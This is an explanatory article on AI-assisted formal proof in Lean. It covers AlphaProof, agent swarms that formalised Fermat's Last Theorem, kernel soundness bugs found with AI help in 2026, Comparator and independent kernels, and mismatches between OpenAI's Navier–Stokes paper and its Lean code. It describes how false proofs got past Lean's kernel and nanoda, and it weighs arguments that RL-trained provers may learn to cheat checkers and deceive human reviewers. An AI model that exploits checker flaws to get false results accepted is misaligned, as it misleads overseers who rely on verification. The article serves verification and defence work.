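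For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions with this property". Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than contestants have. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The combined score was 28 out of 42, which was in the silver-medal range and one point below gold.

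### The value of repeated attempts

Suppose a prover has a 1% chance of proving a particular theorem on each attempt. The chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. An even chance of at least one success takes 69 attempts.

The checker makes so many attempts useful. On average, five of the 500 would be correct, and without a checker a mathematician might have to read hundreds of plausible but wrong proofs to find a correct one. More attempts also mean more chances to hit any flaw in the checker.

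The calculation assumes that each attempt at this particular theorem has a 1% chance of success. It doesn't work if 1% is an average over many theorems. If a prover has a 2% chance per attempt on half the theorems in a collection and no chance on the rest, its average is 1%, but 500 attempts at each theorem will prove only about half of them.

AlphaProof's results look more like this second case. The longer search used 360 times as much computing as the short one (twelve TPU-hours against two TPU-minutes). If every past Olympiad problem that the short search missed had a 1% chance of being solved in each further two TPU-minutes, the longer search would have solved about 97% of them, but it solved about 16%. The comparison is rough because one long search differs from many short ones, but it suggests that search alone had little chance of solving many of these problems until training on variants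 changed the model.

### From single tactics to teams of agents

Newer systems often use general-purpose language models. An agent built on such a model plans the argument in ordinary language, writes a whole Lean file, compiles it, reads the errors and revises the file. In one case, a file failed with the error "Ambiguous term". The agent traced this to two imported definitions called `Gamma`, a function on complex numbers and a family of matrix groups, and decided to use the full name.

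*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which a single coding agent formalised basic topology in about 130,000 lines. In another, a swarm of agents formalised a 500-page graduate textbook on combinatorics in about a week. Projects that use swarms have involved tens of thousands of agents and five-figure budgets.

When large teams of agents all edit the same files, they interfere with each other's work, and a change to one lemma can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. Chen and colleagues' platform, Prove2Me, avoids this by storing each theorem's statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can change a published statement, but anyone can submit a proof of it or of its negation.

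An agent can divide a hard theorem by submitting a proof sketch, a complete proof that uses other theorems on the platform, some still unproved. For example, the sketch for the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about cubes in many dimensions, derives it from four lemmas. One lemma is that a certain eigenvalue of a network's matrix is at most the largest number of links at any point. Other agents can prove the four lemmas in parallel or divide them further with new sketches. Once agents have proved every lemma that wasn't divided further, the original theorem is proved too.

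People need to read only the main theorem, the definitions it uses and a few milestone lemmas. Agents can add thousands of intermediate lemmas that nobody reads. Chen and colleagues argue that this is safe because an intermediate lemma matters only if it helps to prove a theorem that somebody has audited. A true but badly worded lemma may be useless, but it can't change the meaning of the main theorem.

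### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for any whole number *n* above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to formalise a proof in Lean, funded until 2029. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that its Claude agents had written between 7 and 17 August.

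The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1990s account of Wiles's proof rather than discovering a new argument, and 106 of their files adapt work from two human projects, one of them Buzzard's. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate.

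Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, where the agents could see which statements were still open. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform, concludes that the agents' environment matters as much as the model. The success after the move is some evidence that the environment helped, but this was not a controlled comparison, and the lab is judging its own product. Tianyi Peng, whose group designed the platform, also works at Anthropic and set up the Fermat project.

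Before the agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. These reviews were useful but fallible. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, a reviewer found that it had approved another false lemma after invalidly cancelling a term. Neither mistake could have led to a false final theorem, since a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false lemma, but agents could have wasted time looking for one.

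After Prove2Me marked the main theorem as proved, the work still needed checking, because the platform compiles each proof separately and assumes that the lemmas it uses are true. If theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both proofs could pass although neither theorem had been proved. Anthropic therefore recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built the whole proof as one Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms are worth checking because, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows, Lean accepted a bogus short proof with a fourth axiom on the list.

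Anthropic also ran two outside tools on the released files. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a trusted statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. The other tool, nanoda, is a separate version of the kernel written in another programming language. It also accepted the proof, though Anthropic had modified nanoda to run faster.

Buzzard then compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The files are public, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. A full build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. Readers therefore don't have to trust Anthropic that the theorem has a valid Lean proof, though they still have to trust it about the eleven days, the cost and how little people helped.

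### What formalisation now costs

The Fermat proof used about six billion output tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem, from an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic gives no price. Smaller projects can be much cheaper. Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes.

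Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a person about a week. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares this with the 17 hours that OpenAI needed for the Lean proof accompanying its 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. He estimates a saving of four orders of magnitude, but he assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook. He also compares hours of human work with hours of machine time, so his estimate is a poor guide to the difference in cost.

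Language models now also help find new results. Anthropic reports that Claude found a new result in work on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. While two of the company's mathematicians examined the result, Claude and a third employee formalised it, and the formal proof passed Comparator. Anthropic adds that writing Lean seems to help Claude with new mathematics, since it can test an idea by trying to prove part of it formally.

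### A correct proof that explains little

Buzzard accepts that the Fermat proof is complete but, according to The Next Web, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true and had a proof they could study. In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, he notes that the agents formalised the 1990s proof, whereas he is working on a more modern one. He also says he still has plenty to do, in a passage that ajs1998 (2026) quotes on the forum Hacker News. For the theorem itself, he had promised his funders only to reduce it to results known by the 1980s, and the agents went much further. But he had also promised other things, including contributions to Lean's library.

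The agents' files would be hard to use for that purpose. Anthropic published an assessment by Claude itself, which lists their main faults:

- The proof has no comments and is not readable as mathematics.
- About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word.
- The versions of major results, such as Ribet's theorem, cover only the cases that this proof needs.
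- After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

These files therefore do not formalise Ribet's theorem in general. The count of 13 million lines also overstates how much mathematics they contain, because about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations elsewhere in the project.

These faults don't make the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem less valid. The kernel checks whether a proof follows the rules, so it accepts the trivial theorem about P and Q as well as Fermat's. People still have to decide which theorems are worth proving and whether a proof contains an idea they can use elsewhere. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that mathematicians have begun using Lean proofs to claim priority for a theorem before they write an explanation that others can follow.

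### When the search finds nothing

A failed proof search shows little about whether a statement is true, so AlphaProof's failure on the two combinatorics problems in 2024 gave no reason to doubt them. Searching for a disproof at the same time helps, because the prover can then settle a false statement by disproving it. If both searches fail, the user learns only how much computation they used.

The prover can't reliably predict whether more time would help. During the Fermat project, one agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another then noticed that proving it as stated would require Ribet's theorem, which was expected to take months. Another step was expected to take weeks, but an agent later finished it in just over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof contained the difficult part.

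## Checking a proof that may exploit a flaw in the checker

Repeated attempts make an unreliable prover useful, but they also give it more chances to get past a faulty checker. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1 in 100,000 attempts to prove a false statement. Over a million independent attempts, it would accept ten false proofs on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 99.995%. To keep that chance below 1%, the checker would have to wrongly accept fewer than about 1 in 100 million attempts.

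The danger also depends on whether the statement is true. If it is true and 1% of the attempts prove it correctly, the million attempts produce about 10,000 valid proofs and perhaps ten bad ones, and even the bad ones reach a true conclusion. If the statement is false, only bad proofs pass. An accepted proof therefore deserves the most suspicion when the result is surprising and came from a very large search.

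The rate of 1 in 100,000 is illustrative. Most of the flaws described below need carefully constructed input, so ordinary mistakes would trigger them far less often than that. But a prover that gets feedback on which attempts passed may return to a weakness it has found, in which case its attempts are no longer independent.

### Lean's four levels of checking

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This makes sense even without any intent to deceive, because a search for anything the checker accepts can produce the same code an attacker would write.

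The lowest level of checking is the editor, which shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks rule out unfinished goals in that proof and unintentional bugs in the tactics that produced it. However, they still appear if the theorem relies on an unproved lemma, so the user has to trust whoever wrote the imported files.

The command `#print axioms` closes that gap by listing every axiom on which the theorem and its dependencies rest. Lean authors mark a missing proof with `sorry`, which Lean turns into an axiom. The list therefore shows whether any proof is missing, along with any axioms an author has added. For a sound result, the list contains at most Lean's three standard axioms. This level of checking still assumes that the people who wrote the imported libraries are honest.

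Dishonest authors have many ways to cheat because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, programs that run while Lean processes the file. Tactics are metaprograms, and most are harmless. But *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that a metaprogram can also change what the word "theorem" does in a file, or write to the user's disk. A metaprogram could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending the proof to the kernel.

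A tool called lean4checker catches that trick. Lean stores the theorems and proofs from each build in files, and lean4checker reads these files and runs the proofs through the kernel again. It also catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of the kernel's results, for example when Lean processes several proofs in parallel. It assumes that the stored files are well formed, but a skilled attacker could create malformed ones. It also assumes that building the project did not compromise the computer, because later checks on a compromised computer provide little assurance.

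The highest level is Comparator, with an external checker switched on. Jason Rute had called for an official tool of this kind in May 2025, in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), so that people could safely check AI-generated proofs and award bounties for them. The organisation behind Lean, the Lean FRO, then developed Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes these steps:

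1. The user writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, without a proof.
2. Comparator builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
3. It exports both to a plain data format.
4. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition that the theorem's statement uses, is the same in both exports.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
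6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user has chosen this, through nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

Because the proof is exported, Comparator loads only a description of it and never has to load the files that the untrusted code produced. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, Comparator itself, the challenge file, and at least one of the kernels. The documentation's example configuration leaves the nanoda kernel off, and a user who keeps that setting depends on Lean's kernel alone.

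Comparator also assumes that the user has not already compiled the solution, because compiling a malicious file could have altered the challenge. Opening a Lean file in an editor to look for blue check marks runs its metaprograms. Someone with an untrusted proof should therefore start with Comparator rather than work up through the lower levels.

Comparator's check is not enough when a challenge asks for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose a challenge asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Comparator will accept the proof because every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

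The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator only for high-risk situations. An earlier edition, written when Comparator still used only Lean's own kernel, gave proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as examples. The present edition adds "unaligned AI". Reserving Comparator for such cases fits poorly with the manual's own definition of malicious code. If unreviewed AI proofs count as malicious, then Comparator is the appropriate check for any that somebody intends to rely on.

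### The kernel bugs of 2026

In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found a series of faults in Lean. The table lists the five best documented, with the release date of each fix.

| Fixed | What failed | Who found it | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Lean's kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator unaffected |
| 28 July | Lean's kernel | Ramana Kumar | Comparator fooled; nanoda fooled only in an outdated version |
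| 14 September | Lean's kernel (stored answers) | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 14 September | Lean's kernel (a skipped check) | Selsam, with the same models | nanoda fooled |
| 14 September | Lean's runtime | Selsam, with the same models | Kernels that don't use the runtime unaffected |

The bug Hulin found could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if a malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes for the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator keeps untrusted code away from the kernel, so the bug did not affect it.

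Three days later, Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for nearly a century. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar produced his proof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

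*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains what went wrong. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of data-type definition. Lean normally checks that part before passing the definition to the kernel, so the proof had to use a metaprogram to send the definition to the kernel directly. The bug was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. The outdated version of nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug. The proof was constructed so that the old nanoda would accept the part that Lean's kernel didn't check.

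On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and nanoda's fix was already a week old. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered around the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

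In a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one of its two writers, Max, says that Kumar knew about the bug and used it playfully to publicise his new company, and that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it cheated. So the case shows that a false proof could pass the strongest recommended check if the user's nanoda was a week out of date, but not that such a proof could fool people who looked at it.

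The developers then examined the kernel more closely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs that they fixed by 10 August, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could let a false proof pass Comparator when it used only Lean's kernel.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the three faults Selsam reported next. In one, the kernel reused earlier results, so the outcome of a check depended on which checks it had already run. An OpenAI agent used this fault to construct two false proofs, both of which nanoda rejected. In another, the kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not determine what kind of object it was processing. Both the kernel and nanoda accepted the resulting false proof. The third fault was in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for Lean programs. All three required deliberately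 constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check strangers' proofs rather than their own.

Other proof assistants have had similar problems. Claude Opus 4.6 helped find bugs in Rocq's kernel in 2026. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and that for all he knows someone will find another tomorrow.

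### Native evaluation and a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation. Lean can prove that 2 + 2 is not 5, for example, by working out both sides. Normally the kernel does this itself by applying the definitions step by step, which is slow for large calculations. In native evaluation, which is much faster, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. The kernel accepts the axiom without repeating the calculation.

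Native evaluation makes the compiler part of the trusted base. Lean's libraries also give some functions two versions, a logical definition for proofs and a faster one for compiled programs, and native evaluation relies on the two always agreeing. If they disagree on even one input, Lean can prove a contradiction.

The security company Trail of Bits found such a disagreement while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. When a function that extracts part of a text was given an extremely large position, its logical definition gave an empty result, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Trail of Bits used this one in September 2026 to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, shortly after Anthropic had published its genuine proof.

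Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside the short proof. The kernel had worked correctly, because the theorem follows from the false axiom that native evaluation had supplied. Listing the axioms exposed the problem immediately. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the related memory fault about 90 minutes after the report, and the team adopted it within about three hours. Another contributor removed the disagreement itself five days after the report. The faulty function had been in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

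Up to version 4.28 of Lean, all native calculations relied on one general axiom that the compiler is correct. Since version 4.29, Lean's standard commands for native evaluation have added a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see which results came from the compiler. A short list of such calculations in a well-tested tactic may be an acceptable risk. The manual describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside `bv_decide`, a tactic for binary arithmetic, because the extra code it relies on is fixed and vetted. A prover that can write its own calculations has much more room to find one whose compiled result is wrong.

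External checkers can't verify proofs that use native evaluation because they have no access to Lean's compiler. A proof that has to pass lean4checker or Comparator must therefore avoid native evaluation. The 11 Kimina proofs that failed the stricter rule in *ProofGate* may all be correct, but external checkers can't confirm them in their present form.

### How far independent checkers fail independently

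A presentation on Lean's design (Lean, 2026) argues that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. If two checkers each wrongly accept 1 in 100,000 attempts, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly accept only 1 in 10 billion. Over a million attempts, requiring both to accept a proof cuts the chance that any false proof passes from nearly certain to 0.01%.

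This no longer holds if the two checkers accept even a small share of the same false proofs. Suppose the second checker accepts one in ten of the false proofs that the first accepts. Then one attempt in a million passes both, and the chance of at least one false proof passing in a million attempts is about 63%.

The bugs of 2026 suggest that overlaps are common. In September, one false proof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda because they shared a fault. Mario Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, had the fault behind the Collatz disproof because he had ported that part of it from Lean's kernel. Adding Lean4Lean to the check would therefore probably not have helped somebody with an outdated nanoda. Lean4Lean also uses Lean's runtime, because it is written in Lean. The library that handles large numbers can be a common weakness too. Lean can no longer be built with old versions of one such library,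 GMP, because their bugs could lead to unsound results.

One reason for the overlaps is that Lean's logic has no complete written definition. Thomas, who works on Lean metaprograms and wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* with Max, complains that the kernel's behaviour serves as the definition. Anyone writing a new kernel has to check difficult cases against the old one and may copy its mistakes. The people involved also overlap. The announcement of a new external checker in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) acknowledges support from the Lean FRO, which develops the official kernel.

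The Collatz disproof exposed another weakness in multiplying the two checkers' error rates, because the two bugs it exploited were unrelated. Multiplying makes sense for attempts that arrive at random, but somebody who knows a bug in each checker can write one proof that exploits both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns users about this and advises them to update nanoda along with Lean. Updating removes the easiest attacks, which combine known bugs, but it can't remove bugs that only the attacker knows.

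A second kernel is still well worth having. Nanoda rejected both false proofs based on stored answers, and its current version rejects the Collatz disproof. Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean never had the September fault that fooled nanoda. An attacker who wants to fool several current kernels needs either a bug they all share or a separate bug in each.

### Testing, verifying and shrinking the kernel

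The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison that Lean dates to April 2026, runs many kernels on the same tests. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, in languages that included Rust, Haskell, Java and COBOL. Fifteen of them rejected all 97 invalid proofs, including Lean's own kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean. Each of the others accepted at least one invalid proof, declined a test, crashed or ran out of time. Six checkers, including two pairs of closely related ones, accepted the same invalid proof, which again suggests that kernels tend to fail in the same places.

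Lean4Lean also failed to accept 7 of the 150 valid proofs, but the Arena ranks checkers by wrong acceptances before anything else.

In its timings, Lean's kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest checker takes about one. Rechecking is quick enough that there is little reason to rely on a single kernel for an important result. But the tests are public, and developers can correct their programs until every test passes. A perfect score is therefore evidence against the faults that somebody has thought to test, but only weak evidence against others.

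Proving the checker correct could rule out faults that nobody has thought of. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports a correctness proof for parts of Carneiro's checker, which can handle all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's kernel. The work has uncovered one soundness bug. However, Thomas notes that nested data types, the feature behind the Collatz disproof, are among the last areas left to formalise. The unproved parts of a kernel are likely to be the complicated ones, where bugs are also most likely. Because the correctness proof is written in Lean, a sceptic would want several kernels to check it.

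A smaller kernel would be easier to verify. Lecture slides from ITP School 2023 list two systems with kernels simple enough to verify, Milawa and Candle. Kumar co-wrote Candle, and his company uses it.

Lean can't simply switch to such a kernel, because its users depend on features that need complicated rules. Breitner's lean-inductive-models instead translates Lean's data types into simpler forms, which is meant to let a kernel for a simpler logic check the result. It rejected both of the false proofs that exploited stored answers. A program listed in the Arena as ind-models, apparently the same one, takes about 7% longer than Lean's kernel to check Mathlib. That slowdown looks modest, given that the translation removes one of the most error-prone parts of the kernel from the trusted base.

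### A bet on whether people would notice

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* mainly announces a $256 bet between Max and Thomas. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, is wrong, and survives at least 48 hours of attention from two or more experienced Lean programmers. The proof could exploit a bug or rely on a subtly wrong statement. Both expect more soundness bugs and expect models to exploit them, so they disagree only about how well people can detect the resulting proofs.

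Max argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on theorem proving. Training a model to get past both a checker and its human overseers could make it better at deceiving people in general. He points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the September bugs because researchers asked them to look or while cheating on another task.

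Thomas replies that a false proof has to leave traces. Whatever a metaprogram did during the build, Comparator's export contains the finished proof as plain data, which a Lean programmer can examine without running the attacker's code. Even a simple inspection would have caught the false definition in the Collatz disproof. When that definition is written as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. A program could apply the same test to every definition in a suspicious proof. Attacks through metaprograms also need certain unusual commands, which a text search can often find.

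Thomas has the better argument when proofs are short, and how quickly people explained the Collatz disproof supports him. He is less confident about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since models can now easily write 100 million lines. Anthropic's Fermat proof is already too long for anyone to read in full, and a proof of similar length for an unexpected result would have no earlier human proof to support it.

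When somebody discovers a kernel bug, anyone who has kept the exported proof can recheck it with the corrected kernels. A claim that a proof "passed Lean" is more useful if it names the checkers and their versions, because readers can then tell which known bugs the proof might have exploited.

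## Comparing the checked theorem with the published claim

AI companies often publish a result twice, as a paper for people to read and as Lean code for a proof checker. If several up-to-date checkers have accepted the proof, and an expert has confirmed that its formal statement expresses the intended theorem, there is very little room for doubt about the theorem. But the check covers only the code, so it supports the paper only as far as the paper matches the code.

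*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by an AI system. In the first, the system receives a correct formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if Lean accepts any proof of that statement. In the second, the system must translate the text itself, preserving the meaning of every definition, lemma and argument. Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong.

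### A correct translation of a wrong proof

Their simplest example is the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof with two steps. The first was to factor the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², on the grounds that it has the root −1 twice and the root 1 once. The second was to conclude that the product is nonnegative when *x* is at least −1 because both factors are.

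Both steps are wrong. The polynomial equals 1 at *x* = 0, but the product equals −1, and *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The square is never negative, and neither is *x* + 1 for the values in question. When the user asked for the argument as a Lean proof that compiles, the model found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Anyone who heard only that the proof "compiles in Lean" might believe the original argument.

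The same thing can happen to a correct argument. A second example is the theorem that if *A* is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of *A*² add up to at least zero. The written proof first changes coordinates to make *A* diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips that step and uses the fact that the sum is already a sum of squares. For a 2 × 2 matrix with *a* and *d* on the diagonal and *b* in the other two places, the sum is *a*² + 2*b*² + *d*².

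Bastounis and colleagues trace this to the usual loop, in which a system revises its draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that loop compares the accepted proof with the original, and if the original is wrong, the system has to depart from it to finish. The repaired proof helps a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it misleads one who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its lemmas.

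### What OpenAI announced about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize problems. The official problem offers four alternatives, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that smooth solutions persist, and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

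On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. The main theorem of its paper, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, concerns the equations

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* − *ν*Δ*u* + ∇*p* = *f*,  ∇ · *u* = 0

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* an outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. According to the theorem, for every positive viscosity there is a force and a flow with these properties:

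- The force is smooth, and is zero outside a bounded region of space and time.
- The fluid starts at rest.
- The flow is smooth at every time before *t* = 1 and stays within a bounded region.
- The fluid's kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.
- Its highest speed is unbounded as *t* approaches 1.

Most of the difficulty is in the first condition. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if *f* is defined as the left-hand side, but for a flow that blows up, that force would normally blow up as well. OpenAI's paper describes a shrinking vortex whose infinite terms cancel, so the force stays smooth through *t* = 1. A formal statement that required the force to be smooth only before *t* = 1 would look almost the same and be far easier to prove. It therefore helps that OpenAI used a statement from the DeepMind collection.

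The paper's scales show how the speed can grow without bound while the energy condition still holds. With *τ* = 1 − *t* as the time left, the vortex core has a radius of about *τ*<sup>1/2</sup> and a height of about *τ*<sup>1/2−*h*</sup>, where *h* is a constant between 0 and 1/100, so its volume is about *τ*<sup>3/2−*h*</sup>. Its speed is about *τ*<sup>−1/2−*h*</sup>. Volume times speed squared is about *τ*<sup>1/2−3*h*</sup>, which shrinks to zero as the speed grows.

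OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the company's account of how it got the proof. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that other people had solved two of the prize problems, its researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

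The agents had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra, a different and weaker model, then wrote the Lean formalisation, which took another 17 hours. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

Outside mathematicians quickly believed the result, although they were slow to read the paper. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave them confidence that the result was correct. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting but that the paper "is not written for humans". The mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human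 side". In September, then, most of the confidence in the 166-page paper came from the Lean check, which did not cover the paper itself.

### One derivative too many

Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and published two mismatches in early October. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions on a flat square whose opposite edges are joined. Let *N* stand for taking the derivative in one fixed direction, (√2 − 1, 1). Given a function *F* whose average is zero, the lemma recovers the function *N*<sup>−1</sup>*F* whose derivative in that direction is *F*, and bounds its size. Write ‖*G*‖<sub>*r*</sub> for the largest value that *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches, ignoring signs. The two versions are:

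- Paper: ‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+4</sub>
- Lean: ‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+5</sub>

The constants *C* and *K* may depend on *m* but not on *F*. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of *F* to give the same conclusion.

The extra derivative comes from a slightly wasteful argument. *F* is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂), and larger numbers mean finer ripples. Undoing the derivative divides each wave's height by (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂, apart from a constant factor. This divisor is never zero for the waves that matter, but it can be small; for *k* = (12, −5) it is about −0.03. The division can enlarge a wave, but by at most a factor of about 1 + |*k*|, where |*k*| is the length of *k*. Taking *m* derivatives of the result contributes *m* more such factors.

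If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the heights of its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|)<sup>−(*m*+4)</sup>. The *m* + 1 enlarging factors reduce this decay to (1 + |*k*|)<sup>−3</sup>. The number of waves with |*k*| near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × *r*<sup>−3</sup>, or 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with the exponent −4, which is also finite but requires *F* to have one more bounded derivative.

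The paper's version of this step appears to be right. The weaker bound in the code was still enough for Lean to accept the final theorem, but a mathematician who wanted to use the *m* + 4 bound in other work could not cite the formalisation as proof of it.

The second mismatch is larger and occurs in the part of the proof showing that two solutions with the same starting point and the same force must be identical. The paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball using the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound follows easily from the other. The paper cites a published theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof instead uses a more elementary property of the same operators. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because its bound holds at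 every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

When the team told GPT-6 Astra which bounds they suspected, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. This doesn't show how well it would find mismatches without that hint. Bastounis and colleagues call the manual checking delicate and very time-consuming, and according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, they noticed the problem only after two weeks of detailed work.

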